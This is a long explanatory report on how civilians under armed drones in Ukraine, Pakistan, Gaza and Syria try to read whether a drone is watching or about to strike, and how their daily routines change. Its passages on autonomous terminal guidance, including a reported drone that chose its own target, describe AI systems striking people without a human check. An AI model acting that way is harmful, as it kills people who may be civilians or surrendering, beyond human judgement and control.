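# How People Living Under Armed Drones, Police Robots and Automated Border Surveillance Read and Respond to Machines

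## What machines are these, and what does it mean to read their intent?

On the morning of 4 August 2026, Yurii, a 52-year-old man who had come to the Ukrainian city of Kherson to sell vegetables, heard a drone buzzing but could not see it through the bushes. He first tried to show his aubergines and courgettes to whoever was steering it. The drone came at him, he ran, and an explosion by his car left him with concussion and shrapnel wounds, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Я показував* ("I was showing it"), a news report from the same day.

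Many people now face a version of Yurii's problem. Armed drones have flown for years over parts of Pakistan, Gaza, northeastern Syria and Ukraine. Police forces send robots and drones to incidents in cities, and towers with cameras and radar stand along parts of the borders of the United States and Europe. People who encounter these machines seldom know who controls them or why they are there, so they work it out from sound, height, movement and past experience. They are trying to infer machine intent, meaning what a machine, or whoever controls it, is going to do next. A machine's operator is the person who steers it from a distance or approves what it does.

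Not knowing why a drone is overhead is itself a harm. *Frequently Asked Questions* on drones, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes fear, stress and a constant sense of helplessness among civilians, especially where nobody on the ground can tell whether a drone has a military, security or humanitarian purpose.

### Six kinds of machine

The machines differ in how well an operator can see a person, how long they stay and what they can do.

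| Machine | What its sensors show | How long it stays | What it can do to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-endurance drone (a large aircraft without a crew, such as the Predator or Bayraktar TB2) | A wide area, by day and night, from high up | Many hours | Fire missiles, or find targets for other weapons |
| Quadcopter (a small four-rotor drone) | Close video of one street, house or person | Usually under an hour on a battery | Hover, follow, drop a grenade |
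| FPV drone (a small drone that a pilot flies through its own "first-person view" camera) | A narrow view forward, often of poor quality | Minutes | Fly into a person or vehicle and explode |
| Ground robot (wheeled, tracked or legged) | A view from near ground level | Hours | Carry supplies or wounded people, watch, fire a gun |
| Police robot | Close video, often with sound | As long as the incident lasts | Search, relay a voice, and in rare cases kill |
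| Surveillance tower | Movement across a wide stretch of ground | Permanently | Alert officers, who then come |

FPV drones are the newest of these machines to appear in large numbers. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven companies in Ukraine made about 5,000 in 2022, and by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million a year. Many carry low-resolution analogue cameras, and the ICRC notes that operators using them often struggle to tell a lawful target from an unlawful one.

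Drone types are harder to tell apart in practice than on paper. Ynet's *Putin's ‘human safari’* (2026) calls the machine that chased Yurii an FPV drone. The footage in CBS News' *Videos shows drone attacking vegetable vendor in Ukraine* (2026) fits that description, as the drone hovers around a man trying to evade it, then flies towards him and explodes. Yurii said that it hit the car. But the RBC-Ukraine report also describes the drone dropping something, which is what a quadcopter or a bomber drone does. If the type is unclear even with a survivor's account and a video, a person listening from behind a bush has little chance of identifying it.

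An unarmed machine that only watches people can still be the first step in an attack. *The Humanitarian Impact of Drones* (Acheson, Bolton and colleagues, 2017) points to many cases in which unarmed drones contributed to airstrikes by other aircraft. Similarly, a surveillance tower cannot physically stop anyone, but it can lead officers to the people it detects.

Ground robots mostly haul things, though some carry guns. *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*, from the Ukrainian government-run outlet UNITED24 Media, gives the defence ministry's count of 203,019 supply and evacuation missions between January and November 2026, with the monthly figure rising from 7,511 to 31,769. The Lieber Institute's *The Continuing Autonomous Arms Race* (2025) describes a December 2024 attack near the village of Lyptsi in which Ukrainian forces used only ground robots and FPV drones against Russian positions.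 Police robots have killed far less often. In the best-known case, Dallas officers in 2016 used a remote-controlled robot and plastic explosives to kill a man they suspected of being a sniper.

### Who or what is deciding

A person steers a remotely operated machine. An automated machine follows fixed rules, such as a tower that raises an alarm whenever something moves or a long-range drone that flies a route loaded before take-off. An autonomous machine selects its own actions or targets without a person approving each one.

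The US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon is the usual one: a weapon that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets" without further human input. A UN expert group has agreed similar wording for lethal systems. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the standard view and argue that it is too broad because it includes decades-old missile interceptors and even landmines. Their objection is reasonable, since a landmine chooses its victim by a fixed rule, pressure on a plate, and so is both automated and autonomous under this definition. For any particular machine, it is more useful to ask which steps a person still performs: finding a target, choosing it, or completing the attack.

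In 2026, Ukraine offers the most answers to that question. Drones now account for over 95% of battlefield strikes there, according to former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov (cited in Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). People choose most of the targets. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes the military AI in use as still mainly "human-in-the-loop", meaning a person takes part in each decision.

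A pilot steers a large share of these drones until impact. Fibre-optic drones trail a cable that carries the video and the commands, so radio jamming cannot cut the link. Vivdych (2026) reported in September, in *20% to 70%*, that they make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

The other answer to jamming is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. While the video link still works, the pilot picks a target on the screen and locks onto it. Software then tracks the target in the camera image and steers towards it, even if the link fails. The Kyiv Independent likens the tracking to the autofocus on a decent digital camera. Forces News, a British military outlet, says this final phase covers the last 500 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, which many FPV drones can reach, a drone flies that distance in 18 seconds.

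Guidance of this kind has spread quickly. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, says it arrived at scale on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on mid-range strike drones in 2026. It spread because it makes drones more accurate. According to estimates that the Lieber Institute cites, adding AI raised the share of FPV drones that hit their targets from 30–50% to around 80%. In *Smart weapons*, an undated statement, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine counts more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use against enemy targets and aims to put such systems on every front-line drone. It adds that a human operator makes the final decision on whom or what to strike.

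That assurance is probably accurate for most attacks, but the operator's contribution is shrinking. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that drones with machine vision could not distinguish targets independently. By October 2026, a user in Martyshchenko's *Знайшов* ("Found it") was praising newer software for picking out, from a kilometre away, a target that the operator might not even see. An operator in that position approves a target the software has proposed, which takes less judgement than finding and examining it.

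*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that AI systems typically do not find, select and engage targets independently. There are exceptions. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported that Ukrainian investigators had recovered an Nvidia computing module and readable object-recognition software from the wreckage. A drone whose operator had already picked the target could use the same parts, so they do not by themselves prove that this drone chose its own. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that activists at the talks in Geneva in November 2026 said armed forces had used drones that strike independently in select instances but had not rolled them out widely.

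Plain automation is common but gets less attention. Most Ukrainian drones that strike inside Russia fly pre-programmed routes, though operators actively control some of those aimed at high-value targets, according to a Russian security source reported by the state agency Tass and cited by the defence publisher Janes. Border towers are also automated in this sense, to the extent that their software flags movement and leaves the response to officers. Ground robots and police robots are mostly remotely operated.

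### Why the difference matters from below

Each arrangement calls for a different response. If a person is steering, a raised hand or a crate of vegetables might change that person's mind, provided the picture is clear enough and the operator is willing. When a long-range drone flies a fixed route, there is nobody to persuade, and the only sensible response is to take shelter. A motion alarm just detects waving as more movement.

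What happens to a person facing an autonomous weapon depends on which categories its makers trained the software to recognise. Ukraine's defence ministry describes one training dataset of five million battlefield frames, with targets that include tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and other drones. The ministry's description doesn't mention a category for people who are surrendering.

Last-stretch guidance complicates this further, because control can pass from the pilot to software during a single attack. If a man drops his rifle while the pilot is still choosing a target, the pilot can see him do it. If he drops it ten seconds later, after jamming has cut the link, no one is watching and the software keeps steering at him. The pilot of a fibre-optic drone can turn it away until the last moment. The two kinds of drone may look and sound much alike from the ground, because they differ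 by a thin cable and some software.

Harmless machines can cause the same confusion. The ICRC warns that commercial drones adapted by armed forces can look identical to those flown by aid workers.

### Two problems of reading

The evidence on these encounters concerns two problems. The first is that people must work out whether a machine is watching, passing, searching for somebody else or about to strike. Engineers use the term "legibility" for how quickly and correctly an observer can infer a machine's intent from its movement, lights, sound or words, and roboticists have given it a formal measure. Armed forces usually have good reasons to keep legibility low, while police who want a frightened man to come out of a house have good reasons to raise it.

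The other problem is that the operator, or the software, must read the person. Sometimes this depends on a compliance signal, an act meant to show that someone is harmless, obeying or giving up. In other cases, a long-endurance drone has been overhead for days, and analysts infer who a person is from their pattern of life, the record of their movements and contacts. No single gesture then counts for much. People may not know that such a record exists, let alone which habit in it looks suspicious.

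Solving one of the two problems can make the other worse. Someone who expects a strike has good reason to run, but running may lead an operator to take that person for a fighter. Standing still may look innocent, but it makes the person an easier target.

A compliance signal can fail in three ways.

- **It is not seen.** The camera is too poor, the light is bad, a wall or a tree is in the way, or the link has already gone.
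- **It is not understood.** The gesture reaches the operator or the software, which takes it for something else. The ICRC's concern about autonomous weapons is of this kind: they may be unable to recognise or interpret signs of surrender reliably.
- **It is not honoured.** The operator sees the signal, knows what it means and attacks anyway.

These failures call for different remedies. Better cameras help with a signal that nobody saw, and agreed gestures or better training help with one that somebody misread. Neither does anything about an operator who means to kill civilians, where what remains is law, discipline and the prospect of punishment. (Civilians are protected under the law of war whether they signal or not; the rules on surrender protect fighters who clearly express an intention to give up.)

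The three failures are hard to tell apart afterwards, because from the ground they all end in the same explosion. Kherson is one of the clearer cases. The regional governor, Oleksandr Prokudin, said the operator could clearly see that the target was an ordinary man selling vegetables. Prokudin speaks for one side in the war, and nobody has heard from the operator. Still, by his account the drone circled the car for about a minute, in the morning, which makes it hard to believe that the operator saw nothing. The operator may have misread the scene, but more likely did not care. That explanation also fits a wider pattern in the city. The Lieber Institute reported in early 2025 that residents suspected Russian forces of training their pilots on civilians.

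### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what is known about these encounters comes from interviews in a few places. Researchers and journalists have interviewed people who lived under American drones in Pakistan, Israeli drones in Gaza, Turkish drones in northeastern Syria and Russian drones in Ukraine. Others have talked to migrants at the borders of the United States and Europe, and to residents of cities where the police use robots. Acheson and colleagues complained in 2017 that the important reports on drones and people tended to be single case studies or to appear in academic journals with few readers, and the material is still scattered.

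Danger limits whom researchers and reporters can interview, and for how long. When reporters interviewed residents and police in Kherson for RFE/RL's *Ukrainians In Kherson 'Hunted' Daily By Russian Drones*, drone attacks constantly interrupted them. Where researchers cannot enter an area, they rely on local groups, lawyers or guides to find witnesses. These intermediaries tend to know people hurt by strikes, so the interviews are likely to include too many victims and too few people who are unbothered by the drones. Interviews also leave out people who were killed, which matters a good deal when judging which signals work. A government or an army usually decides which video clips the public sees, and Ukraine's president shared the Kherson footage himself.

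Advocacy organisations wrote much of this literature. For example, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and Article 36, which campaign on weapons, are among the publishers of *The Humanitarian Impact of Drones*, whose editors say they want to undermine denial of the harm. The testimony such groups collect is still worth using, but because of their aims, what witnesses say they saw and did deserves more weight than an author's estimate of how common it was.

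The shortage of comparison groups is the hardest gap to work around. A family that stops gathering outdoors under drones may also be living with shelling, raids and poverty. Without similar families who face those hardships but not the drones, nobody can say how much of the change the drones caused.

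## How do people tell whether a drone above them is watching or about to strike?

People judge whether a drone is watching or about to strike mostly by its sound, then by how it moves, and then by local knowledge such as the hour, the weather and who flies what in the area. In nearly all the encounters below, a person was steering the drone, so people on the ground were guessing at the plans of an operator they could not see. But even some small drones fly without anyone steering them. *Deadly drones* (2025), a bulletin from the UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine (HRMMU), notes that most short-range drones there carry live cameras, but that some have no camera and follow pre-programmed GPS routes.

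### Sound

In Kherson, a buzz overhead is reason enough to hide. One summer day in 2024, a resident named Serhii heard it, got behind a wall and spotted a drone above him. Moments later, an explosion injured three people at a bus stop (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Hearing the drone does not always help. Andrii Loukin, a 22-year-old mechanic, was cycling home when he heard what he called a swarm of bees, but he could not outrun it and a grenade wounded him. Vitaliy was driving and heard nothing before a drone hit the back of his car, although the operator's video shows it flying about 1.2 kilometres along the road towards him. The noise of the car probably covered the sound. Both men's accounts are in Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025), which draws on 59 interviews, 36 with survivors and witnesses.

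Changes in pitch matter most with the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, usually on a pre-set route. Oksana Ruzhenkova lies awake in Kyiv listening for the buzz to grow louder, which means the drone is coming closer, or to fade, which means it has passed. She is one of more than 40 Ukrainian civilians interviewed for New Lines Magazine's *How the Sound of Drones Inflicts Psychological Trauma in Ukraine*. Del Re's *The Sounds of War* describes the sequence Kyiv residents know: a rising whine, the engine cutting out, a pause, then the explosion. Because a Shahed is built to explode at the end of its flight, these listeners only need to know whether it is coming for them, which is an easier question than most people under drones face. Even so, a woman from Kryvyi Rih told New Lines that the greatest stress was not knowing "whether it would strike or fly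 past".

Sound was a much less useful warning under the American Predators over Pakistan's tribal areas, because it hardly ever stopped. *Living with death by drone* (2012), a Los Angeles Times article by one of the researchers who interviewed residents, reports that as many as six drones at a time hovered above villages in North Waziristan and that people heard them day and night. One man interviewed for the study it describes, Stanford/NYU's *Living Under Drones* (2012), said that the drones were always overhead and "you never know when they're going to strike". Unlike these interviews, The Society Pages' *Drones, Sound, and Super-Panoptic Surveillance* (2013), a blog post on the scholar Nasser Hussain's writing about drone sound, treats the buzz as a sign that a strike is imminent.

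The last cue people in Waziristan had was the hiss of the missile. On 23 January 2009 Faheem Qureshi, then 16, was sitting with relatives and neighbours when they heard a hiss and ducked. The missile killed everyone else in the room, at least seven people. On 17 March 2011, more than 40 people met in Datta Khel to settle a community dispute while drones buzzed above them, sounding the same as on any other morning. Pakistani officials knew about the meeting, and survivors later said they had felt secure. Truthout's *Whatever Is Left Is Just Pieces of Bodies and Cloth* recounts, from the same study, that Ahmed Jan then heard a hiss and a missile hit the middle of his circle.

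Operators can also broadcast a false cue. In Nuseirat, in Gaza, Mohammed Nabhan heard a woman pleading for help and a child calling for its mother, then realised the voices came from a loudspeaker on an Israeli quadcopter. The quadcopter killed another man, Abu Anas al-Shahrour, as he went looking for whoever was screaming. Both stories come from an essay in Anthropology News that relies on what Gazans posted online, so they are weaker evidence than an investigated case.

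### What the names record

Many local names for drones come from the noise they make. In Pashto the Predator is *bangana*, a buzzing wasp, according to Dawn's *The report that explains what US is doing to Fata people*. New Lines records the name *bizbizak* in Afghanistan, also after the buzz. Gazans say *zanana*, which means both the machine and its sound. Del Re says it is also slang for a nagging wife. Ukrainians call Shaheds "mopeds".

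People gave these names to drones they hear more often than they see. A father of three in Waziristan compared drones to a mosquito because you know they are there even when you can't see them. None of the names indicates a drone's model, owner or purpose. A wasp sounds much the same whether or not it is about to sting, and *bangana* likewise applies to a drone that may watch all day and then fire.

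Long exposure makes people more precise. New Lines applies *zanana* to quadcopters, but Mohammed Abdel Hai, a 24-year-old in Gaza City, uses the word only for larger reconnaissance aircraft. *In Gaza, IDF drones infiltrate every moment of Palestinians' lives* (Zbeedat and Suleiman, 2026) reports his explanation that the zanana detects phone signals while quadcopters detect body heat. When the interviewers asked how he knew, he shrugged and said, "We have to know." He may well be right about the sensors, but he could not have learned this by listening to the drones. What people know about drones is partly observation and partly theory that circulates among neighbours, and in interviews they state both with equal confidence.

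### Height and movement

Height mainly helps people tell one type of drone from another. According to Dawn, people in Waziristan could see Predators all day at about 5,000 feet, or 1,500 metres. The FPV drones that Syrian government forces flew against farmers in 2024 could stay below 30 metres. A small drone coming close is a bad sign. Tetiana Kravchuk, a lawyer in the Kherson suburb of Antonivka, hid among trees and heard a drone circle nearer until it was four metres above her, and then it exploded or dropped something that did. But a distant aircraft can still be dangerous if it carries missiles, and some drones fly too high to notice at all. Militarnyi's *The Battle for the "Small Sky"* describes a Ukrainian crew hiding its reconnaissance drone from Russian interceptors by sending it into the clouds, where people below could not have seen it either.

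Hovering is the cue people mention with the most dread, but it is one of the least informative, because operators hover a drone to look for a target, to aim, and to inspect the result. In *Militaries are drone-happy but populations are living in terror*, Elena, who lives in Luhansk, told Pabst that a drone sounds like an old motor scooter under the window, except that it stays, and "you don't know what the person controlling it intends to do". The drone that wounded Loukin stayed over him for several minutes afterwards and then left.

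Circling doesn't reliably show whether a drone is about to strike either. David Rohde, an American journalist whom the Taliban held captive in the tribal areas, wrote that it was impossible to tell from the ground whom the circling drones were tracking. Kravchuk's drone circled before it attacked. Elena describes a drone in Luhansk that circled very low over a friend's son while he lay in the bushes for about an hour, but she mentions no attack.

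If a drone follows one person round corners, the operator is probably interested in that person, but may or may not intend to strike. In September 2024, a drone followed Anastasia Pavlenko, aged 23, as she walked in Kherson, and she escaped unharmed. The next day, a drone took off from a roof, followed her bicycle for nearly 300 metres and dropped a grenade that wounded her in the neck, leg and rib. In Gaza City, a quadcopter followed a man for two streets at night and left him shaking but unhurt, his neighbour told Haaretz. Muhammad Safi, a Syrian farmer, ran from a drone for two kilometres before it hit him.

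A drone that is only watching someone can still put them in danger, because it may be following them to find others to attack. A filmmaker who fought near Kyiv in 2022 wrote in New Lines Magazine's *The Diary of a Ukrainian Filmmaker Turned Soldier* that when a Russian drone spotted a soldier carrying food, it would follow him back to base, and the strike would come there.

A drone on the ground can also be dangerous. Kherson residents saw quadcopters sitting on rooftops to save battery until operators sent them up to attack. In 24 Kanal's August 2026 news report *Розрізняють навіть по звуку* ("They can even tell them apart by sound"), a Ukrainian soldier warned civilians never to approach a fallen or motionless drone. It may have a motion or magnetic sensor that sets it off automatically when a person or car comes near, even if no operator is watching.

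### Time, weather and place

The hour and the weather help people decide when to go out, but are little help in judging a particular drone. Abdel Hai said that quadcopters come to his part of Gaza City mostly between evening and dawn. Syria Direct's *‘Suicide drones’ threaten Syrian farmers’ lives and livelihoods* (2024) reports that some farmers in northwestern Syria went to their fields at night because nobody launched suicide drones then. Going out at night, which protected those farmers, would be dangerous in Abdel Hai's area.

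Such rules also have exceptions where they apply. Dawn reported that Predator operators often fired between midnight and 5 a.m., yet the missile that injured Qureshi came at about five in the evening and the Datta Khel strike came in the morning. Kherson residents told Human Rights Watch that attacks were rarer in rain, which makes small drones harder to fly, and *A ‘human safari’* (Tokariuk, 2025) found that people there stayed indoors on clear days. In Syria the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation, logged drone sightings in early 2024 and noticed that attacks came in waves, one area at a time, so people had good reason to treat the next drone as hostile after a first explosion nearby.

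### Whose drone is it?

People in Gaza have little doubt about who owns the drones, so they worry about what the drones are there to do. Elsewhere, people first have to work out whose drone it is. Lauren Spink, a specialist in protecting civilians, told Pabst that the government, the M23 armed group and private security companies all fly drones in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. In Ukraine both armies use the same kinds of commercial quadcopter, and *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) reports that both also use fibre-optic drones. The musician DJ Crepaque was afraid when he heard a swarm overhead during military training, until someone told him that the drones were Ukrainian.

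Telling the difference has been hardest for wounded soldiers, because a rescue drone also has to descend towards a person and carry an object, the two cues that ought to be the most alarming. Serhiy Kupin, a Ukrainian border guard, was lying injured near Svatove, with Russian positions about a hundred metres away on one side, when a drone came down, looked him over and flew off. When it came back carrying something, he thought he was about to die. It dropped hot tea and a note from Ukrainian scouts, he told the border service, whose footage Kyiv Post reported. His fear was reasonable, since a Russian drone had already hit him that day.

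Another soldier, Serhiy, spent two days in a field of craters in Zaporizhzhia region with a pierced lung, according to Business Insider's *A Ukrainian drone spotted a fellow wounded soldier bleeding out* (2023). When he saw a drone above him, he did not know whether to rejoice or crawl for cover, and called it "a lottery". Larger military vehicles usually carry markings, but nobody can read a marking on such a small drone, according to The Droning Company's *Drone Drops Aid to Wounded Ukrainian Soldier* (2023). KEYT reported that a third soldier, Serhii, was in a dugout where his commander's drone dropped water in small bottles wrapped in paper and tape, and Russian drones dropped grenades, one of which landed half a metre from him.

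Drone operators also struggle to interpret what they see below. One Ukrainian crew could not tell whether a wounded man was Ukrainian or Russian, or even alive, until he wrote out his call sign for them, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Comrade Spotted by Drone Reconnaissance*.

These stories end well partly because survivors are the ones who tell them. Kupin mistook a rescuer for an attacker and lived, but a soldier who lies still because he believes an attacking drone is friendly may not survive to describe it.

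### What a cue is worth

A calculation with invented figures helps to explain why hovering is weak evidence of an attack, even though it happens before so many of them. Suppose that 2,000 drones pass over a district, of which 100 (5%) are sent to attack and 1,900 only to watch. Suppose also that drones hover in 80% of attacks and 60% of surveillance flights, and dive towards a person in 70% of attacks and 5% of surveillance flights.

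| What the person sees | Attacks with this cue | Surveillance flights with this cue | Chance that this drone is attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering | 80 of 100 | 1,140 of 1,900 | 80 in 1,220, about 6.6% |
| A dive towards the person | 70 of 100 | 95 of 1,900 | 70 in 165, about 42% |

Hovering raises the estimated chance of an attack only from 5% to 6.6%, because drones that are only watching hover nearly as often as drones about to attack. The increase depends on the ratio between those two rates, which is 80 to 60, or 1.3, for hovering and 70 to 5, or 14, for a dive. Someone who took cover from every hovering drone would do so about 15 times for each real attack, compared with between two and three times for someone who took cover from every dive.

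A dive comes too late to give people much warning. In July 2026 Khotsianivska, in *Пікірують штопором на швидкості 170 км/год* ("They dive in a corkscrew at 170 km/h"), reported this as a new tactic among Russian pilots in Kherson region. At that speed a drone covers 100 metres in about two seconds. People who wait for a dive will also miss the attacks that don't include one, which were 30 out of 100 in the example. A quadcopter can drop a grenade while hovering, and a Predator can fire without diving.

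The share of drones overhead that are sent to attack matters as much as how a particular drone moves. If that share were half, hovering would raise the chance of an attack to 57% and a dive would raise it to 93%. People in the suburb of Antonivka who ran from every buzz were not necessarily worse judges than the men at Datta Khel who carried on with their meeting, because a small quadcopter over Antonivka was much more likely to have been sent to attack than a drone over Datta Khel.

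### Spotters, alerts and detectors

The useful cues come late, so people have looked for earlier ones. In Idlib, a spotter called Abu Amin watches the sky and warns residents of possible strikes. In May 2024, Syria Direct found him working in an operations room run by armed groups, though it says he belonged to no faction. A spotter can see a drone before its target does, and can learn which launch areas and flight paths tend to end in strikes. But the FPV drones he was watching for flew low and had a range of about ten kilometres, so warnings had to reach people quickly.

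Messages can also change what people expect before they hear a drone. From June 2024, Telegram channels that appear to belong to the Russian military published maps of Kherson with "red zones" in which any moving vehicle would be a target. Human Rights Watch says these posts were not lawful warnings, because civilians stay protected wherever they are. The posts were still a clearer sign of intent than anything residents could infer from a drone's behaviour.

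Word of mouth is less reliable. On 15 October 2024, Volodymyr Mikhin's neighbours told him they had not seen or heard a drone all morning. He drove off, stopped on a hunch at the main street, and something exploded five metres in front of his car.

Official alerts reach far more people, but any one listener hears many false alarms. The monitoring project Air Alarms Ukraine counted 19,219 siren activations across the country in 2025, more than 50 a day. Over 500 of the year's activations were in Kyiv. New Lines found that some people have stopped reacting. Ruzhenkova no longer has the strength to go to the shelter each time and sleeps in her hallway instead.

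In Ukraine, pocket drone detectors have spread from soldiers to civilians. An instructor told Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, that the device analyses nearby radio signals and raises an alarm when it recognises one from a drone. According to 24 Kanal, volunteers and rescue crews in and around Kharkiv now carry detectors, and many farmers keep one in their combine harvester.

An early drone detector, the Tsukorok, was the size of a cigarette packet, and in spring 2024 soldiers queued for months to get one. By the end of that year it was little more than a good-luck charm, a war reporter wrote in IMI's *Will a drone detector save you*. It beeped at Ukrainian and Russian drones alike and missed incoming FPV drones, so soldiers could not rely on it to tell them whose drone was overhead or whether one was about to strike.

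Newer devices give better cues. Janes describes a wearable detector, the Obriy 1.3, that gives the direction of a drone up to four kilometres away. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs almost two and a half minutes to cover that distance, which is enough time to leave a road. United24 Media's *With This Ukrainian Tech You Can Spy on Russian Drones* describes other devices that intercept the video from a Russian drone's camera and show it to people on the ground. This is probably the best cue anyone has found, because someone who sees his own car in the middle of the picture no longer has to interpret the drone's sound.

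All of these detectors work only if the drone transmits a radio signal. A fibre-optic drone is flown through a cable and emits none, and some AI-guided drones have no link to an operator at all, according to Euromaidan Press' *You can't jam what you can't identify* (2026). If a detector is silent, either no drone is near or the drone is one that jamming cannot stop. A fibre-optic drone first reached the city of Kharkiv in February 2026. Euromaidan Press reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said then that radar might help but struggles to detect low-flying drones, and that listening devices could be part of the answer.

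The cable's heavy spool is a drawback for the attacker because the propellers have to work harder and make more noise, according to a Forbes article that Euromaidan Press summarised. At the end of 2025, the governor of Kherson region told reporters that the region was using sound sensors, motion sensors and human lookouts against these drones, the local outlet Most reported.

### How accurate are people's readings?

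Human Rights Watch, the Stanford and NYU team, Haaretz and New Lines recorded what people heard, believed and did, but none of them measured how often people read a drone correctly. Survivors' accounts and attack videos give some idea of how often a drone follows or hovers before an attack. They give almost no idea of how often drones do the same and then leave, because people rarely publish videos of those encounters. Both numbers are needed to estimate how likely a drone that follows or hovers is to attack.

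People are probably better at judging where a bomb has landed than whether a drone is about to strike. Ahmad Sbaih, a writer in Gaza, says in *The Soundscape of Genocide* (The Massachusetts Review) that his family trusts his ear over the news to tell which neighbourhood a bomb has hit. He soon learns from news of the damage whether he was right, so he can improve. A month into the war, he had run home from a strike that seemed almost on top of him but was a kilometre away. A person who hides from a drone that then flies off cannot check their judgement in this way, because the operator may have been watching, lost the target or changed plan. Years of practice can therefore teach people to recognise a type of drone without making them any better at judging what its operator intends.

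Researchers could fairly easily test whether residents can identify drones by sound. Del Re notes that the designers Ruben Pater and Gonçalo Cardoso released a record of the sounds of 16 drone types in 2015, and researchers could start by playing that to residents. To test whether residents can tell when a drone is about to strike, researchers would have to match what people below thought at the time to flight logs or operators' video, which armed forces hold. Those records would need to cover ordinary surveillance flights as well as attacks.

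## How does daily life change under armed drones?

People who cannot tell whether a drone is about to strike still have to shop, visit relatives, get to work and bury their dead. In nearly every case below, a person chose the target. How residents change their routines depends on what they think the drone's operator is looking for. In North Waziristan, American operators were looking for members of armed groups, and residents began to avoid company. In northeastern Syria, where Turkish operators were looking for people linked to a Kurdish-led movement, residents changed their clothes and cars. In Kherson, Russian operators have attacked people who were plainly civilians, and residents mostly try to stay out of sight.

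### North Waziristan: avoiding company

Stanford/NYU researchers interviewed more than 130 people, mostly on two trips to Pakistan in the first half of 2012. Their main witnesses were 69 people from North Waziristan who had seen strikes, lived under surveillance or lost relatives. The rest included officials, doctors, aid workers and journalists. The Pakistani military kept foreigners out of the area, so the witnesses travelled to Islamabad or Peshawar, which could take several days. Nearly all were men, and most of the information about women's lives was second-hand. Reprieve, a British charity, had suggested the investigation, and the Foundation for Fundamental Rights, a Pakistani legal group that represents drone victims, helped arrange most of the witness interviews. The study is therefore good evidence of what frightened people did and why, but not of how many of their neighbours did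 the same.

These witnesses' fears follow from how the United States chose its targets. Operators attacked named individuals in "personality strikes", but in "signature strikes" they attacked men whose names they did not know, because the men's behaviour matched characteristics that officials linked to terrorism. The evidence was the men's pattern of life, a record of their movements and contacts that could justify a missile if it looked enough like that of an armed group. Signature strikes became much more common under President Obama, according to press reports that Stanford/NYU collected.

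The US government did not publish the characteristics. In 2012, the New York Times paraphrased several officials as saying that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or in the company of a senior al-Qaeda figure, were "probably up to no good". The newspaper also reported a joke inside the administration that the CIA took "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a training camp. Officials counted every military-age man killed in a strike as a combatant unless evidence later cleared him.

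It was very hard to live safely in Waziristan because the rule about which behaviour could get someone killed was secret. Residents knew only that some habit could make them a target. Members of armed groups eat together, host guests, travel in company and go to funerals, as everyone else there does, so the safest guess was to do less of everything that people do in groups. Even someone with blameless habits could be standing next to a wanted man when a drone struck. Safdar Dawar, president of the Tribal Union of Journalists, told Stanford/NYU researchers that he worried about this in the market, on the road and at prayer.

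So people stopped gathering. "More than two can't sit together outside," said Sadaullah Wazir, a teenager who had lost both legs in a strike. Sameer Rahman would not let his children visit a house that had guests. Friends who used to sit up talking until one in the morning now went straight home in the evening. Several men said few people went to funerals any more, because drones had struck funerals too. After the Datta Khel strike, elders were afraid to hold a jirga, the assembly that settles disputes among Pashtuns. Noor Khan, whose father had presided over the Datta Khel meeting and died there, said wives and mothers were pleading with the men to stay away.

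Some parents also kept their children at home. One father took his children out of school after he saw the bodies of three children in the rubble of a strike. He had reason to worry, since a 2006 strike on a religious school in Bajaur, another tribal district, had reportedly killed more than 80 people, 69 of them children. But fear of drones was only one of several reasons children left school. Armed groups were blowing up schools, especially girls' schools, and some boys had to earn money because a strike had killed or disabled the family's main earner. The interviews cannot show how many children each cause kept out of school.

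People disagreed about what to do when a drone was overhead. One man said his family ran out of the house in case the missile hit it, while another's wife ran inside. Running about may have been a mistake, because it could have made a frightened family look like people who knew how to dodge a missile. Al-Qaeda operatives in Yemen said they moved around as much as possible when they heard an American drone, according to a New York Times report that Stanford/NYU cite. Satellite video does reach the pilot after a delay, so moving could make a person harder to hit.

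Many residents believed that drone operators found their targets using small tracking chips that paid informants hid in houses and cars. The researchers could not confirm that the chips existed, but the belief changed how people treated one another. Villagers watched strangers and kept people from other villages out. They also suspected neighbours of planting chips to settle feuds that a jirga would normally have dealt with.

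### Northeastern Syria: clothes, cars and roofs

*Living under armed drones* (Ledeganck, 2025) draws on three years of ethnographic fieldwork between 2019 and 2023. Ledeganck lived with local families, recorded life stories and interviews, and used local archives. Living with a family for months can reveal habits that nobody would think to mention in an interview. But Ledeganck does not report the number of interviews or how common any of the habits were.

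The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led army, controlled the area at the time. Turkey regards the SDF as terrorists because of their ties to the PKK, a Kurdish armed group that has fought the Turkish state. Monitoring groups counted 130 Turkish drone strikes there in 2022 and 221 in 2024. Turkey mostly used the Bayraktar TB2, which can stay in the air for up to 27 hours, long enough for an operator to follow someone for an entire day.

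Residents knew this, so they avoided the kinds of car that the SDF used and clothes that people associate with the Kurdish revolutionary movement. Some tried to drive faster, and people built roofs over markets and some busy roads. Ledeganck interprets these habits as attempts to anticipate how Turkish operators would interpret what they saw. That fits the clothes and cars, but a roof leaves the operator with nothing to interpret. Driving faster is the most doubtful precaution, because it shortens the time on the road but may also make a driver look like someone with a reason to flee.

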